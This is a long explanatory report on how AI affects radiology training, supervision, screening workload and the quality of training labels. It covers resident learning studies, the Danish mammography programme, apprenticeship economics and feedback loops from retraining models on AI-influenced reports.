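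The eight readers from other departments learned almost nothing measurable from the labelled images but improved by more than 8 points with the AI on. The two gains need to be separated because comparing only the first and last scores would have made the programme look most effective for this group, which had learned the least.

### Why did only some trainees learn?

The experiments differed in when learners saw the AI's output, how broad the task was and whether anyone had confirmed the answers.

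| Experiment | When learners saw the output | Task | Source of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, 8 residents: no lasting gain | After their own reading | Five abnormalities | Apparently none beyond the AI |
| Breast ultrasound, 12 residents: gain over self-study | While studying each case | One classification scale | Pathology results |
| Hip fractures, 30 students: larger gain than without AI | Beside the image | One yes-or-no question | Apparently none beyond the AI |
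| Thyroid ultrasound, 52 residents: gain that faded | During a guided discussion | One classification scale | A teacher |

There is good reason to expect residents to learn more if they commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, because they have to search the whole image and can then see exactly where they and the AI disagree. The Brescia residents also preferred to form their own view first. But the chest X-ray residents probably answered first and did not learn, while Cheng's students learned even though they saw the highlighted fractures from the start. None of these experiments compared the two orders directly and then tested people without the AI, so the case for answering first rests mainly on reasoning about how people learn.

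Differences in the breadth of the task fit the results better. Cheng's students practised finding one kind of injury on 100 images. The chest X-ray residents had to learn about five abnormalities from 200 images, with only about 40 examples of each on average. Even with the AI on, they missed almost half the abnormalities, and so learned nothing about what to look for from many of those examples. Dao's students also had to look for many findings, and they saw only 15 cases. If breadth matters this much, success with hip fractures is weak evidence that an AI can teach someone to read a whole chest X-ray.

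Confirmed diagnoses should help too, because they let a learner reject the AI's mistakes. Lyu's residents could compare the software's descriptions with the pathology results. Two senior radiologists had reviewed the descriptions beforehand, which is more checking than a resident could expect in ordinary work. But the self-study group also had the pathology results, so access to those results can't explain why the software group did better. The software described each mass's shape, margin and other features separately, which may have shown residents how to get from an image to a classification.

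Cheng's students learned without confirmed answers, perhaps because the AI was rarely wrong. It had correctly classified 91% of X-rays in an earlier test. A less accurate model would give learners fewer correct answers to learn from. In *ChatGPT-4o with faculty guidance outperforms AI-only and traditional learning in ultrasonography training*, Hong, Huang and Gao (2026) had 45 first-year residents study for three weeks with textbooks, with ChatGPT-4o alone, or with ChatGPT-4o and a weekly session in which a teacher corrected its answers. The model answered only 14 of 30 image questions correctly. On the final test, the textbook group averaged 20.3 on those questions, the ChatGPT-only group 21.4, and the group with a teacher 24.2.

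These differences were not statistically significant, and there was no later follow-up. Some of the paper's reported test statistics are also much larger than its averages and standard deviations would produce, which is another reason for caution. The results are at most a hint that residents need someone to correct a weak model's answers.

The comparison groups may explain the differing results as much as any of these features do. Cheng compared an extra session with no session, and Lyu compared the software with studying alone. The chest X-ray experiment compared residents who read the same set of images, which was a harder test of the AI.

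### The never-skilling argument

Savardi's team discusses a worry close to never-skilling, called "decoupled learning", that newcomers who learn their work together with AI may be unprepared for the wider range of real cases. None of the unaided tests above found that trainees read significantly worse after using AI. But the never-skilling argument is about years of training, and researchers have tested some of its premises much more than others.

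| Premise | Tested? |
|---|---|
| Residents learn to read by attempting cases and finding out whether they were right | Partly. Radiology residents improved after studying confirmed thyroid cases, but nobody in these experiments isolated the value of making an attempt first. |
| Residents make fewer independent attempts when AI is available | Partly. The Brescia residents requested AI in 70% of cases, but the researchers did not follow their reading habits over a residency. |
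| An AI's answer teaches less than the attempt it replaces | Only briefly and indirectly. Unaided results were about the same or better after training with AI. |
| The shortfall builds up over years, and other training does not make up for it | No. |
| Radiologists will still need the skill | Partly. Models make errors, and in several experiments more experienced readers were better at resisting wrong suggestions. |

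The argument depends most on the third premise, which the experiments mostly did not test. Cheng's AI session was additional practice, and Fu's residents had a teacher beside them. In the chest X-ray experiment, the residents probably read every image themselves before seeing the software's output, so it did not replace their own attempt. To test the premise, researchers would need to give two groups the same cases and teaching, show only one group the AI's output as soon as they open each case, and later test both groups without it.

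Even a well-designed short experiment could miss harm that builds up slowly. Suppose residents using AI fell behind by one percentage point in sensitivity for every 200 X-rays. A short experiment with eight residents would have almost no chance of detecting this. The shortfall could become serious over several thousand X-rays if it kept growing, but it might equally level off after a few months. Among these studies, the longest follow-up that clearly tested people without AI was Fu's, at four weeks, while residency lasts several years.

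Longer follow-up is feasible. Dai, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Training on contrast-enhanced ultrasound LI-RADS classification for resident radiologists*, retested 45 residents three months after they had learned, without AI, a system for classifying liver lesions. Li's team recommends comparing AI-trained and conventionally trained residents on cases read without AI support, and checking whether improvements last for six to twelve months.

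Some radiologists expect AI to strengthen training. *Artificial intelligence in musculoskeletal radiology* accepts that fracture-detection software might give trainees less direct experience of reading X-rays, but argues that with good teaching the lighter workload could lead to better learning, as happened with calculators in mathematics. The comparison is helpful for tasks that software performs almost perfectly, since residents may not need much practice at those. It is less convincing for finding fractures, where software is less reliable than a calculator is at arithmetic. A model that is right 91% of the time gives a wrong answer on 9 of every 100 X-rays, and the resident has to know enough about fractures to recognize those errors.

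## Who teaches residents when the AI answers first?

In most training hospitals, residents learn largely from the senior radiologists who check their work. The resident reads a scan and drafts a preliminary report. A senior radiologist then reviews the images, corrects any errors in the draft and signs the final version. When there is time, the two go through the case together. At night the resident may be the only person in the building reading scans, and emergency doctors treat patients based on the preliminary report. If the senior radiologist disagrees with it the next morning, the hospital calls this a discrepancy, and both the emergency doctors and the resident should hear about it.

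An invented case shows what the conversation adds. A man has pain in the lower right of his abdomen, and the resident reports that his appendix looks normal on CT. The senior radiologist changes the report to appendicitis, so she learns that she was wrong. He asks her to point to the appendix, and she points to a loop of small bowel. He shows her how to find the pouch where the large bowel begins and follow the appendix from there. Without his question, she might have studied what an inflamed appendix looks like, which she already knew, instead of how to find the appendix.

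### What goes unsaid

Suppose software marks the inflamed appendix as soon as the scan opens. The resident reports appendicitis, and the senior radiologist agrees. The patient gets the right diagnosis sooner. But because the report is correct, the senior radiologist has no reason to ask the resident where the appendix is, so neither of them finds out that the resident can't locate one by herself.

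Tsim and colleagues mention a second-year resident in a similar position. The resident's AI-generated note was flawless in structure and detail, but the resident struggled to explain its reasoning when asked directly.

Supervisors can't count on learners to report such gaps. Tsim and colleagues also cite a 2019 experiment in which 157 first-year medical students examined virtual patients, and 95% to 98% of the students overestimated their performance. Residents know far more than first-year students and may judge themselves better, but a resident whose reports keep matching both the software and the final version gets no sign that anything is missing.

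Residents may also hear less of how a senior radiologist thinks. When a resident asks about a round shadow in the lung, the senior radiologist explains that a blood vessel seen end-on also looks round and shows how to follow it through the neighbouring slices. If the software leaves the shadow unmarked, the resident may take that as the answer and never ask.

Habits that residents pick up from the model are even harder to notice. If the software marks a nipple shadow as a nodule and the resident copies the error into the report, a supervisor may take the mark and the report for two independent opinions. Supervisors also change from week to week, and each sees only some of a resident's cases.

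Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, points out that no single teacher can observe every case a trainee interprets, and suggests that an AI system could look for patterns in the trainee's mistakes across thousands of cases. That could work well if the system compares the resident's reports with biopsy results or with final reports by people who read the images without AI. If it compares them with the output of the model the resident learned from, it will count errors that the resident and the model share as correct.

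### Fewer normal images and fewer second readings

AI also changes which cases are left for people to read. The Capital Region of Denmark introduced AI into its breast screening programme in November 2021. Before then, two radiologists read every mammogram. Afterwards, one radiologist read the roughly two-thirds that the AI scored as likely normal, and two read the rest with the AI's help. *Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening* (Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues, 2024) compared the programme's results before and after the change.

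| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 60,751 | 58,246 |
| Readings by radiologists | about 121,500 | about 77,500 |
| Women recalled | 3.09% | 2.46% |
| Women in whom the programme found cancer | 0.70% | 0.82% |

In the eleven months with AI, radiologists did about 39,000 fewer readings than double reading would have required, a reduction of 33.5%. All the skipped readings were second readings of images that the AI had scored as likely normal. The MASAI trial in Sweden found a larger reduction of 44%.

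Only images that were likely normal got one fewer reading, so cancers made up a larger share of the readings that remained. Roughly 1 reading in 80 was of a woman in whom the programme found cancer, up from 1 in 140, partly because more cancers were found. A resident given this mix would get more practice at judging suspicious findings and less at recognising harmless variation. Which matters more probably depends on how many normal mammograms the resident has already seen.

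When two people read each image, one can be a learner, because the other will probably catch what the learner misses. A programme that uses only one reader has good reason to choose someone experienced. The Danish programme gave the single readings to 19 senior, full-time breast radiologists. This may not have taken any work from residents, since experienced specialists seem to have done most of the double reading too. Residents would lose more in a programme that lets trainees do one of the two readings.

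Disagreements have also changed. Vejborg (2026) explains in *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening* that when the AI and the single radiologist disagree, the case goes to a consensus list and a radiologist always makes the decision. By the end of 2022, the programme had recalled 215 of the 53,438 women the AI had scored as low-risk, and 14 of those recalled had cancer. All 14 cancers were either new or had changed since the previous mammogram, which the radiologists could see but the AI could not.

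A resident would learn a good deal about comparing images over time from those 14 cases, but the radiologist who overruled the AI has to do the teaching. If a colleague, rather than the AI, had cleared the image, the two radiologists could have argued about it, and a resident listening could have learned why a careful reader might think it was normal.

The Danish results have two weaknesses as evidence that AI improved screening. The women in the AI period had waited almost five months longer since their last mammogram, so more cancers had time to appear. The longer wait probably doesn't fully explain the rise in detection, because detection also rose, from 0.64% to 0.96%, among women who had waited between 2.33 and 2.66 years in both periods. The recall rate before AI was also unusually high. Vejborg reports a rate of 2.5% for the previous screening round, so the fall to 2.46% only returned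 recalls to their earlier level.

In February 2026, Vejborg listed data on interval cancers as still to come. Until the programme publishes them, nobody can tell whether its single readers miss more cancers than its pairs of readers did. The published measures also don't cover training, so the programme is evidence that AI changes the supply of cases, but not of how that change affects residents.

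### What robots did to surgical training

Robotic surgery is a better-documented example of a machine that left trainees with less to do. *Learning to Work With Intelligent Machines* (Beane, 2020) describes two years of fieldwork on robotic and traditional surgery in American teaching hospitals. Beane observed surgeons at five sites and used interviews to study how people learned at 13 more.

In traditional prostate surgery, the supervising surgeon and the resident both have their hands in the patient, and the resident does more of the operation as their skill grows. With a surgical robot, the supervisor can do the whole operation alone from a console. The supervisor knows the resident needs practice but will be slower and make more mistakes. A resident may therefore operate for only 15 minutes in a four-hour procedure, and the supervisor can take back control by tapping a screen. Beane told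 his university, UC Santa Barbara, that residents got "ten to twenty times less practice" with the robot.

Beane's paper *Shadow Learning* (2018) reports that only a minority of trainee surgeons became competent at robotic surgery, and that they did so by bending the rules. They specialised in robotics early, at the expense of their general training, and rehearsed in more abstract ways than their profession valued. They also operated at the limit of their ability with little supervision, some by rotating into departments where the senior surgeons knew less about the robot than they did and were willing to let them operate. Beane links these practices to overspecialised new surgeons and a shortage of experts.

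Radiology has a similar weak point. A senior radiologist has never needed a resident's physical help, but a resident's draft report saves some typing. If software writes the draft, the senior radiologist can edit and sign it without involving the resident. On a busy day, teaching then takes time and gives the senior radiologist no immediate benefit.

Lost practice is easier to replace in radiology than in surgery. Any number of residents can read the same stored image, and a wrong answer does no harm if a senior radiologist reads the image before the report goes out. Hospitals can also give residents last year's scans to practice on. In surgery, only one person at a time can cut around a nerve, and a mistake injures the patient. The surgical trainees Beane studied had to break rules to get practice, whereas radiology residents mainly need time, cases and somebody to discuss them with.

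Beane also describes a closer parallel to reading with AI, from investment banking. Callen Anthony, a researcher at New York University, found a firm in which junior analysts collected the output of valuation software and passed it to senior partners, who interpreted it without them. One group ignored this arrangement and did the analysis together. The work was slower and contained more mistakes, but the juniors learned how to value a company. The group also discovered that software packages sometimes differed by billions of dollars in their valuations of the same company. Residents who sit with a senior radiologist to question the AI's output might likewise learn where it fails, which they wouldn't learn from the finished report.

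### Can novices still pay for their training?

The supervisors in Beane's study took over the operation because teaching slowed it down. In *Training in the Age of AI* (2025), an economic theory paper, Garicano and Rayo work out when AI would make it unprofitable for experts to train novices at all.

They start from the premise that novices in many professions do menial work in exchange for training. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, Garicano explains that employers don't simply pay for the training themselves because a rival could hire the trained employee away. The employer therefore has to recover the cost during the training. A law firm does this by billing clients for a first-year lawyer's contract reviews. If AI reviews the contracts, the firm loses that income.

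The model in *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (Kim, 2026) has two main assumptions: a novice has too little money to pay for training and can't make a binding promise to pay later. In the model, AI has two opposing effects. It does the simplest work almost for free, so a novice has to know more before they are worth anything to the expert. It may also make fully trained people more productive, so the expert has more to teach and more to gain from an advanced trainee.

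Garicano and Rayo combine the two effects in an "expertise leverage ratio", the output of a fully trained graduate divided by the output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform the AI. If the ratio is above *e* (about 2.718), training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as before AI.

A simple version of the bargain shows where that number comes from. The novice works without pay and can leave at any time with whatever they have learned. They stay only if finishing the training is worth at least as much as leaving now, so the expert must hold some knowledge back until the end. Let *K* be a graduate's yearly output and *r* the rate at which both sides discount the future. With *t* years of training left, the novice can know enough to produce at most *K*e^(−*rt*) a year, which the expert keeps.

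Over *T* years, the novice's work is worth *TK*e^(−*rT*) to the expert, discounted to the start of training. Longer training gives the expert more years of unpaid work, but the novice has to start with less knowledge. The best length for the expert is *T* = 1/*r*, which is five years at a discount rate of 20%. The novice then starts at *K*/*e*, about 37% of a graduate's output.

If AI working alone produces less than that 37%, the novice outperforms it from the first day and the expert can train novices as before. If AI produces more, the expert has to start novices at a higher level and has less left to teach in exchange for their work. The table continues the example with a 20% discount rate and assumes that AI does not make graduates more productive.

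| AI's output alone, as a share of a graduate's | Length of training | Expert's gain compared with before AI |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 37% | 5 years | Unchanged |
| 50% | 3.5 years | 6% lower |
| 80% | 1.1 years | 51% lower |

The expert loses little at first and much more as the AI approaches a graduate's level. Whether training stops altogether depends on how much of a burden it is for the expert, which this simple version leaves out.

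Radiology fits the model only in part. Residents receive a salary, and training bodies decide how long residency lasts, so a senior radiologist can't extend it to get more work out of them. Governments also pay for some of the training. In the United States, Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, contributes to hospitals' training costs. Radiology therefore already receives subsidies, which Kim mentions as one remedy if AI makes apprenticeship unprofitable.

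The argument applies best to the work that hospitals do get from residents, especially the preliminary reports they write at night. If an emergency department could rely on an AI's preliminary reports, the hospital would have less reason to keep residents on call. Residents would then lose the shifts on which they read scans most independently, even if the hospital kept every training post.

Some senior radiologists may also lose interest in teaching because they are pessimistic about the profession's future. Postal (2026), in *The Grouser in the Radiology Reading Room*, describes a social media post in which a senior radiologist argued against accepting new residents because AI would outcompete them by the time they graduated. Most people who replied laughed this off. Postal suggests that a radiologist who constantly grumbles about the future may already be past their best years as a teacher.

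### How residents could get more teaching

AI could also improve on apprenticeship, in which the cases residents see depend on which patients come in while they are at work. Imaging Technology News' *Study Shows AI Tool Can Help Identify Training Gaps for Radiology Residents* (2026) describes a project led by NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, in which AI tracked the conditions each resident saw every day and suggested what kinds of teaching cases to add when some were missing. The AI identified the gaps and the cases needed with more than 90% accuracy, and residents saw a wider range of disease without losing any real cases.

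That result covers only what residents saw, and a resident who has seen a rare condition once may still not recognise it the next time. But the project shows that hospitals can use AI to widen the range of cases residents see as well as narrow it. Residents also still read the images themselves, which avoids most of the problems that come from showing them an answer first.

Feedback also varies, since some supervisors explain every change to a resident's report and others sign it without comment. Software could compare every preliminary report with the final one and show the resident each difference, including on nights and weekends when nobody is free to talk. This would help most in hospitals with few senior radiologists, but those hospitals may also be the last to get the software. Nciki and Hlabangana (2025), in *Perceptions and attitudes towards AI among trainee and qualified radiologists*,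 surveyed 100 people at South African training hospitals, and none of them used AI in their daily radiology work.

AI might also free senior radiologists to teach. Vejborg puts a single reading at three minutes or less, so the 39,000 readings saved in Denmark come to at most about 1,950 hours. Shared equally among the 19 senior radiologists, that is roughly two hours a week each, which would be a generous amount of teaching.

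The programme has other uses for those hours, though. Vejborg estimates that a full diagnostic examination, with ultrasound and perhaps a biopsy, takes as much work as 30 to 50 readings. In RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload*, the Danish team suggests spending the time on high-risk mammograms and on patients who need follow-up. Teaching would compete with both, so residents are unlikely to benefit unless a hospital sets the time aside for them.

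### Do residents already ask the AI first?

No published survey appears to have asked radiology residents whether they consult AI before asking a supervisor. The nearest evidence comes from other specialties and mostly concerns chatbots. In *Education Research*, a national survey of Italian neurology residents, 50.3% said they often or always used AI instead of textbooks, while 40.5% said they rarely or never did. Of the 65 residents who frequently compared AI's answers with traditional sources, only 18 found AI's answers generally better and more detailed than their professors'. These residents may be replacing textbooks with AI while still taking important questions to their professors.

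Other surveys show that trainees use AI or intend to, but they don't show what it replaces. Tsim and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which 85.5% of doctors in training already used AI tools for clinical decisions, writing or research, and 97.1% had received no formal teaching about AI. *Experiences and Perceptions of Clinical and Graduate Medical Students Regarding AI* surveyed 400 people in Syria. In answers about their plans, 85.5% considered AI useful for answering medical questions during residency and 52% for help with clinical decisions.

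For *Radiology Staff Experiences With Integrating Artificial Intelligence Into Radiology Practice* (2025), Nilsen, Svedberg and colleagues interviewed 12 staff in a Swedish radiology department, including seven radiologists, between September 2023 and May 2024. Participants believed the AI software was especially helpful to junior radiologists and had sharpened their diagnostic skills. One radiologist described brief discussions with a more experienced specialist when problems came up. But all 12 had volunteered, and Nilsen and colleagues acknowledge that people who liked the software may have been more willing to take part. The researchers did not test anyone's skills or count how often juniors asked for help.

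In departments where the software's marks appear as soon as an image opens, residents see the AI's answer first, whether or not they want to. The claim that they then bring fewer questions to senior radiologists is plausible but still based on expectation rather than evidence.

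## What do radiologists' corrections do to the model?

When a radiologist overrules a model, the model usually learns nothing from it. Its outputs depend on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until outputs match labels, and the manufacturer normally fixes these before release. Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021), in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, studied five radiology tools at a US hospital in 2019, and none could learn after installation. Regulators approved a "frozen" version, and any improvement needed another round of approval. Such a model would keep marking skin folds as masses even after a radiologist had dismissed a hundred of them. Her corrections can affect only a later version, and only if they reach the people who train it.

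### Where a correction goes

Suppose the model leaves a small cancer unmarked, and a radiologist sees it and recalls the woman. The radiologist's report describes the mass but need not mention the model, so a later reader may not know about the correction. If the hospital also stores the model's output, its staff can compare it with the report and log disagreements. If its contract and privacy rules allow, the hospital can send those cases to the manufacturer, which may check them, label the images and use them to train a new version.

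Corrections can be lost at every step. Radiologists dismiss many marks without leaving a record, and someone has to keep a log and act on it. People interviewed for *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* commonly described problems with drift, in which a model's performance changes as patients or equipment change. One interviewee had a model that worked well for one group of patients but not for others. A log of corrections could reveal such a pattern if the hospital reviewed it.

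It is unclear how many corrections reach the manufacturer. The simulations described below assume that hospital records become training labels and do not measure how often this happens. AI-influenced records are probably becoming common, though. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (He, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) cites figures showing that 31.5% of US hospitals had already deployed generative AI in clinical work. That figure covers all specialties and does not show how many of the resulting records developers use for training.

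Developers can also build training data without using the log, by taking a hospital's archive of images and using software to extract a diagnosis from each report. The training data then includes the radiologist's corrections and every error she failed to correct.

### How an opinion becomes the truth

Developers call the labels they treat as correct "ground truth". MIT Sloan Management Review's *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* explains that developers use these labels both to train the model and to measure its accuracy. If the training and test labels contain the same mistake, a model that repeats it will score well.

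Lebovitz and colleagues found that such labels can hide a lot of uncertainty. For 11 months, they followed 23 managers with medical training who were deciding whether to adopt the five tools. All five had high reported accuracy against experts' labels but performed poorly in the hospital's own pilot studies. The managers looked for an explanation and began to question the labels.

One of the tools estimated bone age from an X-ray of a child's hand. Radiologists do this by finding the closest match in an atlas of standard images, but hospitals use different atlases, and the same radiologist may give a different answer on another day. Further tests do little to show which answer is right. A developer still has to label each X-ray with one number, so people who rely on the label later can't see how unsure the radiologist was. Researchers measure a model against these labels, other researchers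 cite its accuracy, and a news story may report that it outperforms doctors.

If a radiologist used AI, the label can also hide the AI's influence on her. A report of a normal mammogram produces the label "normal" whether she searched the whole image or relied on the AI not marking anything. A later version of the model trained on her labels can learn to avoid the errors she corrected. The main danger is that it can also learn to repeat the errors she accepted, because those labels agree with the model.

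### When experts edit the model's draft

Developers also need labels that show exactly where a tumour or organ lies. Drawing these outlines by hand is slow, so a developer may have a model draft them and ask an expert to correct them.

Experts who start from the same draft tend to agree more, but this doesn't always make them more accurate. In Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues (2025), *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning*, two radiation oncologists outlined the prostate and nearby organs on CT scans of 15 patients, first by hand and then, two months later, by editing an AI's outlines. The overlap between their prostate outlines rose from 0.78 to 0.89, where 1 is a perfect match. But the edited outlines of the prostate and rectum were generally no more accurate than the hand-drawn ones when compared with a panel's consensus.

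Arjmandi and colleagues suggest that automation bias may have influenced the edits, or that the doctors left differences they considered clinically acceptable. With only two doctors and one product, the study can't separate these explanations. Either way, a developer would have been wrong to take agreement between experts as a sign of good labels.

In *Retinal lesion annotation on fundus imaging*, three annotators corrected an AI's drafts marking lesions, small signs of disease, on 16 photographs of the retina. In the corrected versions, 90% of the lesions came directly from the drafts, which the paper attributes to the drafts' quality. However, one annotator added 20 haemorrhages, about doubling the number in the drafts, while the other two added only one between them. The paper treats the additions as a personal bias because the first annotator had also tended to mark more haemorrhages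 when working by hand. That may be right, but the other two could also have overlooked haemorrhages because the AI had left them out.

Other studies found that drafts helped, or at least did no detectable harm:

- In Dreizin, Zhang and colleagues (2023), *Accelerating voxelwise annotation of cross-sectional imaging through AI collaborative labeling*, an expert outlined internal bleeding on 57 CT scans. Editing an AI draft took a median of 69 seconds, compared with 602 seconds for starting from scratch. A second radiologist, who did not know how each outline had been made, gave the edited drafts an average of 8.4 out of 9 and the expert's own outlines 7.8.
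- Ten readers outlined tumours that had spread to the brain in *Automated segmentation of brain metastases with deep learning*. With AI, their overlap with the reference outlines rose from 0.87 to 0.92, and residents did as well as senior doctors.
- *Clinical validation of an automatic atlas‐based segmentation tool* tested directly for bias from editing. Across 96 pairs of outlines, oncologists accepted only the edited version in eight cases and only the hand-drawn version in four. The difference was not significant (p = 0.39), but the sample was too small to rule out a modest bias.

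In Dreizin and colleagues' study, one radiologist gave the edited draft outlines higher grades on average. The researchers argue that this rules out harmful automation bias, but an expert could improve most outlines and still overlook the kind of bleeding that the AI tends to miss.

Most of these studies also concern outlining something the expert already knows is there, whereas a screening radiologist has to notice a cancer that the model may not have marked. The most relevant figure would be how often experts confirm a wrong AI draft. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* describes a system that always gives clinicians an AI draft when they label signs of diabetic eye disease, but it leaves this question to future research.

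Developers can at least watch for signs of automation bias. *ESR Essentials*, a set of European practice recommendations, advises tracking how closely experts' final outlines match the model's drafts and how long the experts spend editing. If the match improves while editing time falls, automation bias may be the cause. A model with fixed weights can't have improved, but the cases may have become easier.

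### One thousand cancers

Uncorrected errors can do the most damage when they are concentrated in one kind of case. In an idealised set of 1,000 cancers, the model marks 900, and radiologists report all of those. The 100 it misses are all of one type, which looks different from everything else in the training data. The manufacturer trains the next version on the radiologists' reports, and that version gives each type of image its most common label. If radiologists report fewer than half of the 100 missed cancers, the new version will label all images of that type as cancer-free.

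Radiologists who search independently catch 60 of the 100 missed cancers, but only 30 if they come to rely on the model. This drop is slightly steeper than the one among Taib's readers.

| The 100 cancers that the model misses | Radiologists search independently | Radiologists rely on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Reported as cancer | 60 | 30 |
| Reported as normal | 40 | 70 |
| What the next version calls this type | Cancer | Normal |
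| Wrong labels among all 1,000 cancers | 4% | 7% |

With independent radiologists, the 60 corrections outnumber the 40 errors, so the next version learns to find this type of cancer. With reliant radiologists, only 30 labels are correct, and the next version learns to classify the type as normal. Overall label quality differs by just three percentage points, so an audit of a random sample of cancers might not reveal the problem.

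Selective feedback would also make the model look more sensitive than it is. Its true sensitivity is 90%, but it would appear to be 93.8% with independent radiologists (900 of 960 reported cancers) and 96.8% with reliant ones (900 of 930).

Real training is less abrupt because models usually produce a score, and a manufacturer can choose to mark images that score well below 50%. A model that had learned to give this type a 30% chance of cancer might still mark it, since that is far above the average risk in screening. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) reports experiments, including some on classifying non-medical images, in which bias grew less when a model's outputs behaved like random samples from its training data. In the cancer example, such a model would call the type normal about 70% of the time, while one that always chose the most common label would do so every time.

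The manufacturer can also improve the training data by adding reports from before the AI arrived. If radiologists caught 60 in every 100 cancers of this type back then, the old cases would have to outnumber the new ones by more than two to one before most labels for this type were correct again.

This problem can occur without AI. *Feedback Loop Failure Modes in Medical Diagnosis* describes how studies of diagnosed patients shape what doctors look for, so if doctors tend to miss some kinds of case, the resulting evidence can lead them to keep missing those cases.

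### Simulations of retraining

Researchers have studied this kind of feedback mainly in intensive-care records. Adam, Chang and colleagues (*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, 2020) trained models on records of 31,269 stays to predict which patients would die. They assumed that a false prediction of death could come true, because doctors who believed it might give the patient comfort care instead of treatment. The record would then show a death, and the next version of the model would learn from it.

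About 10% of the patients died, and the researchers set each model to raise a false alarm for 20% of the survivors. For every 1,000 patients, this means 100 deaths and 180 false alarms. If doctors followed every prediction, the next set of records would list 280 deaths, including the 180 false alarms. In the simulation, the false alarm rate kept rising as the researchers updated the model.

Updating the model every year worked better than leaving it alone when the model did not affect the labels. But when its errors could become labels, the updated model performed worse than one that nobody had updated since 1997. The damage was smaller when simulated doctors followed only some of the predictions.

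In one experiment, false alarms increased because the threshold for predicting death shifted. The area under the curve stayed stable because the model's ranking of patients barely changed. A manufacturer that checked only the area under the curve would have missed the problem.

In *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) found that large neural networks deteriorated faster than simple models because they were better at fitting the wrong labels. Frequent updates did little extra harm if the researchers kept the original training data, but did more if old data dropped out. The team also tried several ways of finding the wrong labels automatically, but on one of its comparison datasets, which covered credit risk, none did better than chance.

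The most useful result for radiology is that a simulated model deteriorated considerably less when a random half of its errors were corrected than when a stricter threshold halved them. In the first case, the model made errors on 20% of negative cases, and half of these errors were corrected before they became labels. In the second, it made errors on only 10% of negative cases, but all of them became labels. Both models started with about the same number of wrong labels, but random correction removed errors of every kind, whereas the stricter threshold removed only borderline ones.

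Radiologists correct the errors they can see, and may miss nearly all the errors of a particular kind. Their corrections could therefore protect a model less than the same number of corrections to randomly chosen errors would.

*Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2022) simulates a different problem, which arises when the model is right. The model predicts that a patient is likely to die, doctors act on the prediction, and the patient survives. The patient's record then links dangerous signs with survival, and a later version of the model trained on such records may learn that the signs are harmless.

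The study used data on 130,000 patients from two hospital systems. In the main retraining simulation, the researchers assumed that only 5% of correct warnings prevented a death and that neglecting patients classified as safe caused a little harm. After one retraining, the area under the curve was 0.74, compared with 0.82 without these effects, and specificity was 27% instead of 44%. Averaged over all the retrainings, specificity was 48% instead of 60%, so the first result is somewhat extreme.

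Using one model can make a later model perform worse, even if the later one has never been in use. In another of the team's simulations, doctors used a model that predicted kidney injury, which sometimes leads to death. They prevented some of those deaths, which changed the records the researchers later used to train a separate model of mortality. At the 5% rate, the mortality model's specificity fell from 63% to 58%. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) explains theoretically how a score can be miscalibrated when it replaces one that led doctors to intervene.

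These figures don't transfer directly to a model that detects cancer. If a radiologist acts on the model's mark and a surgeon removes the tumour, the pathology report still confirms that the mammogram showed cancer. The problem Vaid and colleagues describe is more relevant to models that predict whether a patient will develop cancer, because treatment can prevent the predicted outcome.

### A test with chest X-rays

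To test repeated training on images, He and colleagues trained a model to write reports on 9,781 chest X-rays, then trained a second version on the first one's reports, and so on for four generations. Each later version started from the same original model and used the same real X-rays, but the only reports it was trained on were its predecessor's.

The reports became almost identical. The share that were unique fell from 96.2% at first to 0.9% by the fourth generation, and the vocabulary shrank from 8,186 words to 94. The rate of false reassurance, meaning reports of no acute findings despite serious disease, rose from 13.3% to 40.3%.

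The direction of the effects is clear, but their size is uncertain because some of the paper's figures conflict. The fall in its overall safety score is given as 70% in one place and 55% in another. According to the paper, the last version of the model detected only 30% of collapsed lungs, but elsewhere the paper gives the share of all images in which that version reported a collapsed lung as 95%.

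More importantly for radiology, nobody corrected the reports between generations. The experiment shows what could happen if radiologists signed every draft unchanged and developers discarded all earlier reports. In related experiments, He and colleagues found that mixing in real data slowed the decline, while adding more AI-generated data did not prevent it. Radiologists' edits might also slow the decline, but that would depend on which errors they caught.

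### How to protect the labels

The most direct protection is to take labels from pathology and follow-up instead of radiologists' reports. Suppose half of the 70 cancers that reliant radiologists called normal are diagnosed within a few years. If the manufacturer relabels those images, 65 of the 100 labels for that type of cancer will be correct, and the next version will learn to find it.

Relabelling old images with later diagnoses takes time, and somebody has to link each diagnosis to the right image. Some of the cancers may not have been visible on the original mammogram, so relabelling those images would teach the model to find disease in images that don't show it. The AI may also have influenced which patients had a biopsy. For bone age and many other findings, a biopsy couldn't provide the correct label. The imaging informatics society SIIM lists the limitations of using reports, pathology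 and outcomes as labels among the objectives of a training session for developers and users.

Hospitals could also store each radiologist's reading before showing her the AI's output. Adam and colleagues recommend recording clinicians' opinions immediately before and after they see a prediction, and excluding unreliable cases from updates. They consider this feasible only for a random fraction of patients, because it disrupts the work. The AI can still influence a first reading, since people can carry over biases from earlier cases. Even a fully independent reading can be wrong. In the example, it would restore the 60 correct labels but leave 40 cancers labelled normal.

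An easier measure is to record which reports radiologists wrote with AI. The record would need to include the model version, what it displayed and when the radiologist saw it, because the software may have run without influencing her. Developers could then give more weight to unaided reports, or use only those. But a hospital that runs AI on every examination will soon have no new unaided reports, and its old ones will become less representative of current patients and scanners.

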